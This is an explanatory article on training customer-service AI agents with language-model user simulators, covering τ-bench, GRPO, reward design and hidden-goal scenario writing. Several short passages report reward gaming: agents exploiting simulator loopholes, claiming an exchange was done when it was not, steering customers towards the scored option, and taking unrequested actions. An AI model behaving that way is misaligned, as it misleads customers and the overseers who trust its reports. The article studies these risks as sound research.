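# Language-Model User Simulators in Reinforcement Learning for Agents

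## What a simulated user does in agent training

A user simulator is a program that plays the human side of a conversation with an automated assistant. Researchers have built such programs since the 1990s, at first to develop telephone booking systems. In the current form, both sides are language models. The simulator plays a customer, patient or student from a short written brief. The agent, which is the model being trained, talks to the simulated user and can also call tools, which are functions that look up or change records in a computer system. Reinforcement learning trains the agent by having it attempt a task many times, giving each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

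### One episode in a simulated shop

Much of the work in this field uses τ-bench, a 2024 suite of customer-service tasks maintained by the software company Sierra. It has airline and retail domains, each with a database, a set of tools and a document of rules the agent must follow.

One retail task has a customer named Yusuf Rossi. Only the simulated user receives the scenario instruction, which gives his name, his postcode and the number of an order that has just arrived. He wants to exchange the mechanical keyboard in the order for a similar one with clicky switches, and the smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, he will take one with no backlight. He is fussy about details and wants everything settled in one go.

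The agent sees only the shop's rules, a description of each tool and what the customer types. What Yusuf wants, including the fallback he may not mention at first, is the hidden goal, which the agent has to find out by talking to him.

A successful run goes roughly as follows. The customer asks to exchange two items. The rules require the agent to identify him first, so it asks for an email address or a name and postcode and uses a tool to look up his customer number. It then makes further calls to retrieve his order and list the keyboards and thermostats for sale. When the agent tells him that the keyboard he would like best is out of stock, he states his fallback. The rules allow only one exchange per order, so an agent that exchanges the thermostat first can no longer exchange the keyboard. The agent must also get an explicit yes from the customer before making any change. It then records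 the exchange in the database with a single call that contains the two old item numbers, the two new ones and a payment method for the difference in price.

The scoring code then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced, regardless of the steps the agent took. This method is known as a state check. Some tasks also require the agent's messages to contain a particular fact the customer asked for, such as how many items of clothing are in stock. The reward is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise, so an agent that gets the thermostat right but the keyboard wrong receives a reward of 0.

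τ-bench also contains a near twin of this task, in which the same customer would rather exchange only the thermostat if his preferred keyboard is missing. The two conversations can open with identical words and yet require different final databases. An agent that never raises the missing keyboard cannot reliably get both right.

The whole conversation, tool calls included, is an episode, or rollout. The agent's policy is its way of choosing what to do next: for everything it has seen so far, a probability for each possible next message or tool call. (The word has nothing to do with the shop's written policy, which is a document.)

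Both models sample their words at random, so an agent can succeed at a task in one attempt and fail in the next. τ-bench therefore has two scores. Pass^1 is the success rate, and pass^k is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If c of n recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to pick k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. The benchmark averages this over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 0.75 on that task but a pass^4 of 15/70, or about 0.21. For a shop with thousands of customers, the lower figure may be more informative.

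When the benchmark was released in 2024, the best agents solved fewer than half of the tasks. In 2026 Sierra put the ceiling for text agents at about 85%. Some of the rise may come from changes to the benchmark, since Sierra had by then repaired many of the original tasks with fixes from outside users.

### Why recorded conversations are not enough

A simulated user can respond to agent messages that don't appear in any recorded conversation. A firm with a call centre already has thousands of real conversations, which are simpler to train on and work well enough for imitation, where the model learns to write what the human clerk wrote. In reinforcement learning, however, the agent often says things that nobody said before, and the user's next message depends on what the agent has just said. Suppose the clerk in a recording asked for a postcode and the customer gave one. If the agent asks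 for an email address instead, the recording contains no reply to that question, and playing back the postcode would make no sense.

Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* that no set of recordings, however large, is guaranteed to contain the best strategy. Their solution was to fit a model of the user to the recordings, then let the agent learn by trial and error against that model.

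Real people could answer any question the agent thought of, but training requires too many conversations. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on 165 τ-bench tasks, going through the set 25 times with eight attempts at each task per pass. One training run of one model therefore took about 33,000 conversations of up to 30 turns each. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited 451 people to play the customer in the same 165 tasks three times over, producing roughly 500 conversations. Training with people at the scale of *MUA-RL* would need more than sixty such studies.

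### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, everything outside the agent is called the environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the environment as having a state, which the agent may see only in part, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. For a chess program, the transition function includes the rules of chess and the opponent's replies, and in τ-bench it includes the shop's software and the customer.

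These two parts behave differently. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary program code runs, and the same call on the same database always has the same result. When the agent sends a message, the simulator writes the reply:

u(t+1) ~ P_sim( · | z, h(t), a(t) )

Here u(t+1) is the user's next message, z is the scenario instruction, h(t) is the history of the conversation and a(t) is what the agent has just said. The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". P_sim is the simulator, taken as a probability distribution over all the messages it might write. The agent has a matching rule, a(t) ~ π( · | h(t) ), where π is its policy. The scenario z is missing from the agent's side, and that absence is what makes the goal hidden. (Strictly, the two histories also differ, because the agent sees the results of its tool calls and the customer does not.)

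Training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward:

J(π) = E[ R ]

The expectation E averages over the scenarios, the agent's random choices and the simulator's random choices. The quantity that training maximises, J, therefore depends on the simulator. Replacing the simulator with a different one, or with a person, changes J and may change which policy is best.

If the simulated Yusuf gives his whole brief in the first message, including his fallback, the agent earns no extra reward for asking him about the missing keyboard and has no reason to learn to ask. If he mentions the fallback only when the agent reports that the keyboard is out of stock, asking becomes the only dependable way to succeed. The scenario and the scoring are the same in both cases. In the formula, the user's messages are part of the environment, so training code leaves them out when it updates the agent.

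### From hand-written rules to prompted models

The first simulators exchanged coded acts, such as "provide destination: London", instead of sentences. The simplest, from 1997, was a table of how often each user act followed each system act in recorded calls. It used only the system's last act and had no goal, so a simulated caller could ask for London and then for Paris. Later models added explicit goals and some memory.

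In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues tested whether the quality of the simulator affected what a dialogue system learned. They fitted three user models to 697 recorded calls to travel-booking systems and trained a flight-booking strategy on each. Strategies earned points for every detail filled in and confirmed, and lost one point for every system action. The strategy trained on the crudest model, a simple table, scored 129.9 with that same model as the user, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system. With the most elaborate model as the user, its score fell to 62.9. Strategies trained on the better models still performed well with the simple table. A high score with the training simulator can therefore be very weak evidence that a strategy will work with other users. All the users in this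 experiment were simulated, so the results do not show how any of the strategies would have done with real callers.

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the design that then became standard. The simulator has a goal, made up of constraints (a bar, central, serving beer) and requests (name, address, phone number), and an agenda, which is a stack of things still to say, with "goodbye" at the bottom. Each turn, it takes one or more items off the top. When the dialogue system gets something wrong, the simulator adds a correction to the stack. For example, if the system offers a wine bar, "no, beer" goes on top and comes out next. The probabilities were simple enough to set by hand, so the method needed no recordings. After training on simulated dialogues, the system was tested with 40 people looking for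 bars, hotels and restaurants in an invented town, and 145 of 160 conversations ended with a correct recommendation. This is evidence that a policy can carry over from simulated users to people, though the domain was narrow and the trial did not include a rival system.

*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) judged rules of this kind infeasible for complex tasks that lack an explicit agenda. The alternative was to learn the user's behaviour from data. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) had already done this with a neural network that generated natural-language sentences. Policies trained with this network outperformed policies trained with an agenda-based simulator, both when each policy was tested on the other's simulator and when they were tested with real users.

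In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) warned that an agent could learn to exploit the errors and loopholes of a learned user model, making failed dialogues look successful. They thought rules were safer for that reason, and their own simulator, which played a customer buying cinema tickets, was mostly rule-based.

Large language models removed most of the work of building a simulated user. A general assistant model can play Yusuf Rossi from a paragraph of instructions, with no rules or recordings, and reply sensibly to nearly anything the agent says. τ-bench used a simulator prompted this way to test agents. Such simulators moved from testing to training in 2025. That August, Zhao and colleagues described their system as the first to put simulated users inside the reinforcement-learning loop for agents that use tools. OpenAI's GPT-4o played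 the customer, and the agents were open models from the Qwen3 family, trained with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each episode against other attempts at the same task.

Two details of that work affect how much to trust its results. Zhao and colleagues dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent give customers the facts they asked for, because they found it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent could therefore earn full reward for a correct database without answering the customer's question. On the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, the largest agent scored 67.3 in retail, 45.4 in airline and 28.3 in telecom. It had trained on earlier versions of the retail and airline domains, but not on telecom. Telecom is also harder, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the whole gap.

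Other groups took the idea beyond customer service in the same year. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the UserRL framework offers simulated users for persuasion, travel planning and clarifying vague requests. Another 2025 project rewrote precise requests into vague ones so that the agent would learn when a clarifying question is worth asking.

### What the builder has to decide

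Anyone who sets up such training has to specify the terms of the formula. They first need infrastructure that can run thousands of episodes with a second model responding during each one. They then need scenarios with goals that the agent can discover only by asking, and users who vary in temperament and difficulty. A prompted model may depart from its instructions or reveal too much, so the builder needs a way to keep it on task, as well as a rule for ending the conversation. The builder also has to decide whether to prompt a general model or train one to play the user, and then choose its size, model family and budget. In some tasks, the user must be able to act as well as talk, for example by changing a setting on their phone. Simulated patients, students and therapy clients present additional difficulties because a database seldom records whether the conversation helped them.

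These choices should be judged by whether the trained agent serves people better. A rising training score doesn't show this, because it measures success with the simulator. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones, creating an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with people. They studied testing, so their results don't show how much an overly cooperative simulator harms what an agent learns. However, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that tests with real people confirmed UserRL's gains.

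## Running training episodes with a model as the user

In each training step, the current agent holds a batch of conversations with the simulated user, a program scores them, and the training code adjusts the agent's weights before the next batch. MUA-RL, the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, ran for roughly 130 steps. Each step used 32 tasks attempted eight times each, for a total of 256 conversations.

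### One step, in order

For each attempt, the program first loads a separate copy of the shop's database, so an exchange recorded in one attempt can't affect another. All eight attempts at Yusuf Rossi's task start with the same data and the same scenario instruction.

The simulator writes an opening message, which the program passes to the agent. If the agent outputs a tool call, the program runs it and adds the result to the agent's context. If the agent outputs a message, the program sends it to the simulator and adds the reply to the agent's context. This continues until the conversation ends or reaches a cap on turns. Because both models sample at random, the eight conversations soon diverge.

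Each finished episode gets a reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how an episode did compared with the others in its group:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G) ) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of episode i, G is the number of episodes in the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight attempts at Yusuf's task succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, about −0.58. If six attempts succeed, the advantages are +0.58 for a success and −1.73 for a failure. The rarer outcome always has the larger advantage in absolute value. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task in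 that step.

Finally, the training code updates the agent. It makes the agent's words more likely in episodes with a positive advantage and less likely in episodes with a negative one. For each episode, GRPO maximises

min( ρ_i A_i , clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL

where ρ_i is the probability of the agent's output under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to move far on the evidence of one batch. D_KL measures how far the agent has drifted from a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and β sets the penalty for drifting (0.001 in MUA-RL). Older algorithms such as PPO train a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward to expect at each point. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which is simpler and cheaper.

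### Masking the user's words

By the end of an episode, the agent's context contains its own words, the customer's messages and the results of tool calls. The agent needs all of it, because it can't choose the right keyboard without the stock list and the customer's answer. But the loss, which the training code uses to update the model, should cover only what the agent wrote. Zhao and colleagues therefore mask the other tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) by giving them a weight of zero in the loss.

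The reason follows from the probability of a whole conversation. Leaving out the tools, its logarithm is

Σ log π( a(t) | h(t) ) + Σ log P_sim( u(t+1) | z, h(t), a(t) )

Only the first sum depends on the agent's weights, because the second belongs to the simulator. Without the mask, a successful episode would also train the agent to write the customer's lines and the database's replies. The agent might then make up a stock list instead of looking one up.

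The simulator's weights normally stay frozen. If training rewarded both models for completed tasks, the easiest way to raise the score would be for the simulator to give its whole brief in the first message, which would not make the agent any better. A changing simulator would also make scores from different stages of training hard to compare. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), seven of eight processors trained the agent while the eighth only ran the simulator. *EAU* (2026) is an exception. Its environment, agent and user develop together over a few rounds directed by a coding agent.

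### What MUA-RL found

Zhao and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Meituan, trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They began with a "cold start", in which the models imitated about 2,000 synthetic conversations from nine scenarios. In five scenarios, language models played the agent, the user and the tools. The other four used real tool servers. Human experts and a second model removed invalid conversations.

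Reinforcement learning then used τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4o as the user. In testing, GPT-4.1 played the user, and each score was the average of four runs. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's success rates, in percent, on τ²-bench and on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests sequences of tool calls.

| Test | Original model | Cold start only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
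|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | 50.2 | 58.2 | 61.6 | 67.3 |
| τ²-bench airline | 23.5 | 31.1 | 41.0 | 45.4 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8 | 19.3 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| BFCL multi-turn | 19.6 | 26.0 | 19.3 | 28.4 |

MUA-RL's gains are large in its two training domains, retail and airline. They are larger on the original τ-bench, where scores rise from 47.6 to 72.6 in retail and from 18.5 to 46.5 in airline, but the model was trained on those same tasks. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise MUA-RL in *CM2* for optimising on evaluation data.

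Telecom is a fairer test of transfer. There the full recipe scores only 3.5 points higher than the original model, because the cold start lowered the score and most of the later gain made up for that drop. On BFCL, reinforcement learning alone made no difference. The results are good evidence that training with a simulated user improves an agent within a domain, but weaker evidence that the improvement transfers to new domains.

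During training, conversations grew to an average of 21 to 23 turns, while the agent's messages stayed about the same length. The share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all eight attempts rose, and the share it failed in all eight fell. It handed fewer customers to a human, which Zhao and colleagues see as greater efficiency, though a firm would want to check that the agent still hands over the cases it should.

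### Where the reward comes from

MUA-RL used a state check, which takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and accepts any route to the right result. However, it does not cover what the agent tells the customer. τ-bench also requires certain facts to appear in the dialogue, but Zhao and colleagues dropped that requirement because it got in the way of learning to use the tools. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) shows a stricter reward for τ²-bench, which multiplies separate scores for the database, the actions and the communication, so a zero on any of them makes the whole reward zero. This reward covers what the agent tells the customer but makes successes rarer, so a weak agent may have too few to learn from.

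A state check also depends on a correct answer key. Zhou and colleagues note that later audits found faults in the tasks and rewards of the 165-task version of τ-bench. A wrong key distorts test scores and, when used in training, repeatedly teaches the agent the wrong action.

Zhang and colleagues use a checklist to calculate the agent's reward for the many requests that leave no record in a database. They took 8,000 recorded tool-use dialogues and had GPT-5 break down the agent's task in each turn into yes/no questions, each with a weight, conditions for passing and a reference to evidence in the recording. One question is whether the assistant offers a cheaper van when the payment exceeds the customer's budget. During training, a small judge model answers the questions, and the program adds up the weights of those that pass.

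This training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on τ²-bench from 18.6 to 26.8, while training it to imitate the same dialogues left it at 18.4. An existing 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 32.0 without this training. It reached 41.4 after Zhang and colleagues trained it with checklists on 5,000 synthetic dialogues built around τ²-bench's retail and airline tools.

The customer's messages in these dialogues are prerecorded. If the agent passes the essential checklist items, the program sends the next recorded message. Otherwise, it ends the episode. The agent therefore gets no practice with a customer who reacts to what it says, and a sensible approach that differs from the recorded dialogue may fail the checklist.

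Checklists also give an agent a reason to do more than anyone asked, since extra actions don't lower the reward unless an item forbids them. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) addresses this in a simulated company by penalising side effects. One unrequested change reduces the reward to zero or below, however many criteria the agent has met.

An external judge can also read the whole conversation and give it a single score. This suits open-ended goals such as tact, but the score varies from one reading to the next, and GRPO can magnify the variation. Suppose eight equally good conversations get 0.70 or 0.71 at random, four of each. The standard deviation is 0.005, and dividing by it gives advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had succeeded. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer yes/no questions. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*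 (2026) had a judge score the same conversations six times using written criteria, and found that the scores became more consistent during training. Consistent scores can still be wrong, for instance if the judge always prefers long answers.

The simulated user can also supply the reward. It has access to the hidden goal and the whole conversation, but its only information about the agent's actions is what the agent tells it. Yusuf may be satisfied when the agent tells him his exchange is complete, even if the agent never made it. In three-turn conversations, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* compared rewards from the simulator's internal signal with rewards from a judge. Both rewards rose during training, which shows that an agent can learn to raise either one, but not whether it became more useful.

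For a shop, the safest choice is probably to check the state and a few things the customer must be told. The user's verdict is better suited to tasks where satisfaction is the goal.

### Luck within a group

GRPO compares the episodes in a group as though they were attempts at the same problem. They share a brief, but the simulated user replies differently in each. Suppose the agent never mentions the missing keyboard, and in four of eight conversations Yusuf happens to volunteer his fallback. Those four succeed and get an advantage of +1, while the other four fail and get −1, although the agent behaved the same way in all eight.

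Over many groups such luck largely cancels out, because the same behaviour is reinforced as often as it is penalised, but in a group of eight it can easily outweigh the effect of anything the agent did. *SocialRL* (2026) shows in theory that, before scaling, GRPO's update for each turn has the same average as PPO's but varies more, because the group average does not depend on how the conversation has gone so far. PPO's critic does take this into account. Once Yusuf's fallback appears in the conversation, the critic already predicts success, so later messages get little extra credit.

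The simulated user can affect how often an agent succeeds. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang et al., 2026) tested one trained agent on τ²-bench with different simulated users. The agent solved 17.3% of tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the user, 20.3% when the same user model had stricter instructions, and 21.5% with GPT-4.1 as the user. Some of the failures had come from the user's mistakes, and training would have penalised the agent for them.

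Larger groups average out more of the noise. Zhang and colleagues got higher rewards with 48 episodes per group than with 24. Their users were recordings, so the noise came from the simulated tools, the judge and the agent's own sampling. With live users, every extra episode also requires more calls to the simulator, and MUA-RL used only eight episodes per group.

### Giving credit to single turns

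A group in which every episode has the same outcome gives no training signal. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls tasks that produce such groups zero-variance prompts. These groups are common when tasks are hard. For example, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time fails all five attempts with probability 0.95^5, or 77%. *RC-GRPO* (2026) points out that heavy imitation training can cause the same problem, because the model then produces nearly identical episodes. Kong and colleagues measured the problem early in training with two small models and groups of five, and found that 76% and 81% of groups on τ²-bench had no variation in outcome.

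Many of these failures contain good work. An agent may ask exactly the right question and then enter the wrong item number, and GRPO gives the question no credit. InfoPO adds a reward for each turn, based on how much the user's reply changed what the agent did next:

r_info(t) = average over tokens of [ log π( next action | history, reply ) − log π( next action | history, no reply ) ]

To compute the reward, the training code calculates the probability of the agent's actual next action twice, once with the user's reply and once with that reply replaced by "No information found." Suppose Yusuf says he will take a keyboard with no backlight, and the agent then selects that model. If this choice has a probability of 0.6 with the reply and 0.05 without it, the reward is log(0.6/0.05), or about 2.5, treating the choice as a single token. A reply such as "please hurry" barely changes the probability,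 so the reward is close to zero. The training code assigns the reward to the agent's message that drew the reply. The calculation requires no further conversation with the simulator.

InfoPO standardises these rewards within the group and adds them to the usual advantage:

Â = A_outcome + β · g(σ) · A_info

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group, β sets the strength of the bonus (not to be confused with the β in GRPO's penalty), and g is a gate that is largest when all outcomes are equal and shrinks as they spread out. The bonus therefore matters most when the outcome rewards provide no learning signal for GRPO.

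Kong and colleagues tested the method on tasks that required clarifying requests, writing code together or using tools. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the average score was 0.481, compared with 0.416 for UserRL and 0.326 for the untrained model. With the information reward alone, the score fell to 0.319, so rewarding informative questions did not by itself improve the agent's performance on the tasks. Without the gate, the score was 0.425, and the agent asked vague, open-ended questions more often. The gains on τ²-bench were small. The larger, 7-billion-parameter agent solved 18.8% of retail tasks, compared with 17.5% for the best competing method.

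*MIMESIS* (2026) retested InfoPO and UserRL on eight kinds of task with newer models as the user, and the gap between the two methods nearly closed. InfoPO averaged 27.7 and UserRL 26.9 with GPT-5.6 as the user, and 26.3 and 25.8 with Claude Opus 5. Both methods still scored far above the untrained agent.

InfoPO also doesn't fully remove the effect of luck. If Yusuf volunteers his fallback after a greeting, InfoPO credits the greeting. STAGPO, the method in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), instead compares turns from different episodes where the agent has recorded the same state.

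Assigning credit more finely can make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues assigned their checklist rewards to whole episodes, to turns or to single steps. With finer divisions, the agent improved faster at first, but training collapsed sooner. They attribute this to the judge's errors entering the update more often. InfoPO avoids this problem, possibly because its bonus doesn't use a judge, but nobody has compared the two methods under the same conditions.

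### Simulated users in production training

Technical reports on open-weight models show that developers use simulated users on a large scale, though often before reinforcement learning begins. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA generated customer-service rules, tools and scenarios, then simulated 16 conversations for each scenario. It kept successful conversations and dropped scenarios in which all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed. This produced 279,116 conversations in 838 domains, up from 15,588 in five domains for the previous model.

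NVIDIA used these conversations for imitation learning. It considered live conversations too resource-intensive for reinforcement learning and used a method called PivotRL instead. PivotRL selects single turns in recorded expert conversations at which the agent is unsure what to do next, and rewards the agent for acting much as the expert did. Each training step used 256 prompts with 16 responses each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 million episodes, including those on mathematics, programming and other subjects.

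NVIDIA's later models follow the same pattern. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes batches of 8,192 responses, or nearly a million responses over the 120 steps of the larger model's main stage. Its specialist model for agent work then trained on complete episodes, but only in programming, terminal and search tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (November 2026) lists "Conversational Tool Use Pivot" data for tool-calling practice. Training on recorded conversations is cheaper and steadier, but it can't show the agent how a customer would have answered a message that isn't in the recording.

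Meituan's training is closer to the live set-up of MUA-RL. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a program that writes user profiles with different conversational styles and degrees of openness. In the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), every tool-use task for reinforcement learning has a task description, a user profile and scoring criteria, and users' requests vary in how much clarification they need. Across all kinds of agent task, up to 32,000 environments ran at once on about 400 machines.

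At that scale, waiting for the slowest conversation in each batch would leave much of the hardware idle. Meituan's system starts new episodes while old ones are still running, and it trained two to four times as fast as one that waits. NVIDIA does the same, so the agent's weights can change during an episode. To limit the mismatch, NVIDIA keeps the model that generates episodes at most one update behind the model being trained.

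It is hard to tell how much live practice adds at this scale. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that scored 60 on τ²-bench after learning to imitate simulated conversations, without dedicated reinforcement learning. Nemotron 3 Super, trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, averaged 61. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question, but it gives the more expensive method a strong baseline to beat.

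## Writing scenario instructions with hidden goals

The writer of a scenario instruction has to give the simulated user a definite goal, leave the agent to discover it, and make sure a program can check at the end whether the agent met it. The easiest way to get a particular ending is to write it into the instruction, but then the simulated user may tell the agent what to do.

### The parts of an instruction

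*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) presents each scenario as a paragraph of prose. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) splits each scenario into labelled fields: the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and what to do as the conversation unfolds.

One of their retail customers, Ivan Hernandez, wants to know when an order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If the shop can't cancel a single item, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. Otherwise he keeps everything. He knows his name, user ID, city and postcode. He doesn't know whether the order has shipped or whether the shop allows partial cancellations or gift-card refunds, and he has forgotten his email address. The instruction also asks for a polite, brief and firm manner. (Some scenarios add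 a persona, a short description of the customer's age, skills and temperament.)

The goal, the constraint on the refund and the fallbacks together determine the correct final database. The known and unknown facts affect how the agent can reach it. For example, an agent that asks Ivan for his email address has to identify him some other way, because he doesn't know it.

If an instruction doesn't list the facts the user lacks, the simulator may invent them. A τ-bench instruction for a customer, Mei Kovacs, gives her user ID and postcode but no email address. In a transcript that Yao and colleagues published, the agent asks for her email and the simulator makes one up from her user ID. The lookup fails, and the agent has to start again with her name and postcode. A line like the one in Ivan's instruction would probably have prevented this.

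### Disclosing the goal gradually

The simulator also receives guidelines that are the same for every scenario. Barres and colleagues tell it to write one message at a time, put the instruction into its own words, and wait for the agent to ask for specific information before giving it. It must treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown or unavailable, and end the conversation with a special marker if the scenario doesn't contain enough to continue. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) still uses nearly the same guidelines.

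The ban on inventing facts protects the scoring as well as the realism. If the simulator makes up a preference, the agent may act on it correctly and produce a database that doesn't match the answer key.

Gradual disclosure needs more care when the agent has no reason to ask for a detail. No clerk would ask Ivan whether he would accept a gift card if he had to cancel everything. The instruction therefore ties each fallback to something the agent says. Ivan asks to cancel the whole order once he hears that he can't cancel the purifier alone. Another customer, Sophia Silva, wants to book a flight for two and drops the second passenger "if and only if" the price exceeds $500. Without "only if", the simulator might also drop the passenger because the agent suggested it, which would change the correct booking.

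Shi and colleagues set different disclosure rules for different kinds of facts. In their benchmark, a coding agent builds a customer-service agent for a simulated client and can question the client about the business. If a fact is missing from the company's records, the client explains it fully when asked. If the records conflict, the client states which version is current. If people often misread a fact in the records, the client only confirms or rejects a reading that the coding agent proposes.

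A program assembles the client's prompt from a list of facts, so the researchers know exactly what the client can reveal and which facts the developer drew out. A simulator can't leak what isn't in its prompt, so the writer of a shop scenario can leave the correct item number out of the instruction, since the customer never needs it.

### One outcome, with no directions

Yao and colleagues required each instruction to allow only one final database state under the shop's rules. In their example, an instruction doesn't specify the payment method, so the simulated customer may choose a credit card in one conversation and a gift card in the next. Both choices are reasonable, but the answer key contains only one.

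If the instructions leave out the customer's preference and the simulator picks each option half the time, even a faultless agent succeeds only 50% of the time. Its chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts is 0.5^4, or about 6%. In training, the agent may also learn not to ask the customer to choose, because proposing the credit card and waiting for a yes can score better by steering more customers towards the option in the answer key.

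Mei Kovacs's instruction shows two ways to avoid this. She wants a desk lamp less bright than her own, and the shop has three dim ones in stock. The instruction ranks power sources (mains adapter, then battery, then USB), which leaves one lamp. She also asks for a bigger water bottle, and seven in stock would qualify. The instruction tells her to drop the bottle exchange when the agent asks for confirmation, so it doesn't matter which one she would have chosen. If the agent skips the confirmation that the rules require, it will probably exchange the bottle and fail.

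The correct outcome can also be no change, as when Ivan decides to keep his order. These scenarios give the agent practice in refusing requests, but an agent that does nothing also passes the state check, so they need a second test, such as a check of what the agent told the customer.

The instruction should describe what the customer wants and leave the method to the agent. For example, Sophia wants the same flight she took on 10 May but doesn't know its number, so the agent has to find her old reservation. If the instruction included the flight number, the agent could skip that step. Scoring should also leave the method to the agent. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) passes a conversation only if it reproduces every reference tool call, including the parameters and output. An agent that reaches the right result by a different route can therefore fail. A state check would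 avoid this.

To find ambiguities, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran it with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the conversation and revised the wording, repeating this until they were satisfied. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with few or no successes. Even so, they later examined 40 failures by a GPT-4o agent and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions.

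Checking tasks with low success rates is a sensible way to find ambiguous ones, but it won't catch an instruction that reveals too much, since that makes the task easier. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that using one particular agent to refine the instructions may have introduced bias.

### Exploring a database to find the goal

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and τ-bench has only 165. Many automated methods work backwards: they take a sequence of tool calls and have a model invent a request that would lead to it. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, argue that this produces too many conversations in which everything goes smoothly, because the method usually starts from sequences that worked. Their own method lets a conversation run in a live database and derives the instruction from what happened:

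1. A model called the Architect expands a short description of a business into a rule book and a database that enforces the rules. In the published example, a corporate travel portal, the database rejects a fourth flight on the same trip.
2. The Set Designer, another model, fills the database with records close to such limits. Where a rule allows N of something, the data starts at N − 1. It also adds plausible wrong options and near-equivalents that the agent must tell apart.
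3. Two more models, a client and a consultant, then talk to each other. The consultant can read the database and the rule book, and offers a menu of things that are currently possible. The client chooses a goal and asks for it in everyday language, sometimes vaguely or with a change of mind. If the client wants the cheapest option, the consultant looks up which one that is.
4. The consultant makes the changes in the database. If the database rejects one, the consultant explains the problem and suggests an alternative.
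5. The state of the database at the end becomes the answer key.
6. The system rewrites the dialogue as an instruction for a simulated user. It keeps the client's aims and what the client could see, and removes tool names, table structures and internal identifiers.

Because the software produced the final state, at least one route to it exists. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) instead prompts a model to write the user's goal, hidden attributes, initial state, target state and expected tool calls together. This is simpler, but the model may describe a target state that the rules don't allow, so someone still has to run the task to check.

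Zeng and colleagues made more than 20,000 tasks in over 2,000 environments, covering eight fields including retail, healthcare and finance. The Architect succeeded in 68.5% of attempts, the Set Designer in 72.8%, and exploration in 99.3%. Exploration cost an average of 1.24 yuan.

The published difficulty counts cover 10,000 tasks. Only 51 are simple, with direct commands and explicit details. In the 6,161 intermediate tasks, the agent must choose by description or ask for clarification. In the 3,788 advanced tasks, the customer may hold a false belief, have several layers of fallbacks, or describe a desired result without naming the steps.

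To score an attempt, Zeng and colleagues count the differences between its final database and the answer key:

DIFF(s_a, s_b) = Σ_T | rows(T, s_a) △ rows(T, s_b) |

Here s_a and s_b are the two versions of the database, T runs over its tables, and △ selects the rows that appear in one version but not the other. The agent succeeds only if the total is zero. One booking with the wrong price gives a total of 2, because the correct row is missing and an incorrect one is present. The comparison excludes technical fields such as automatic ID numbers and timestamps.

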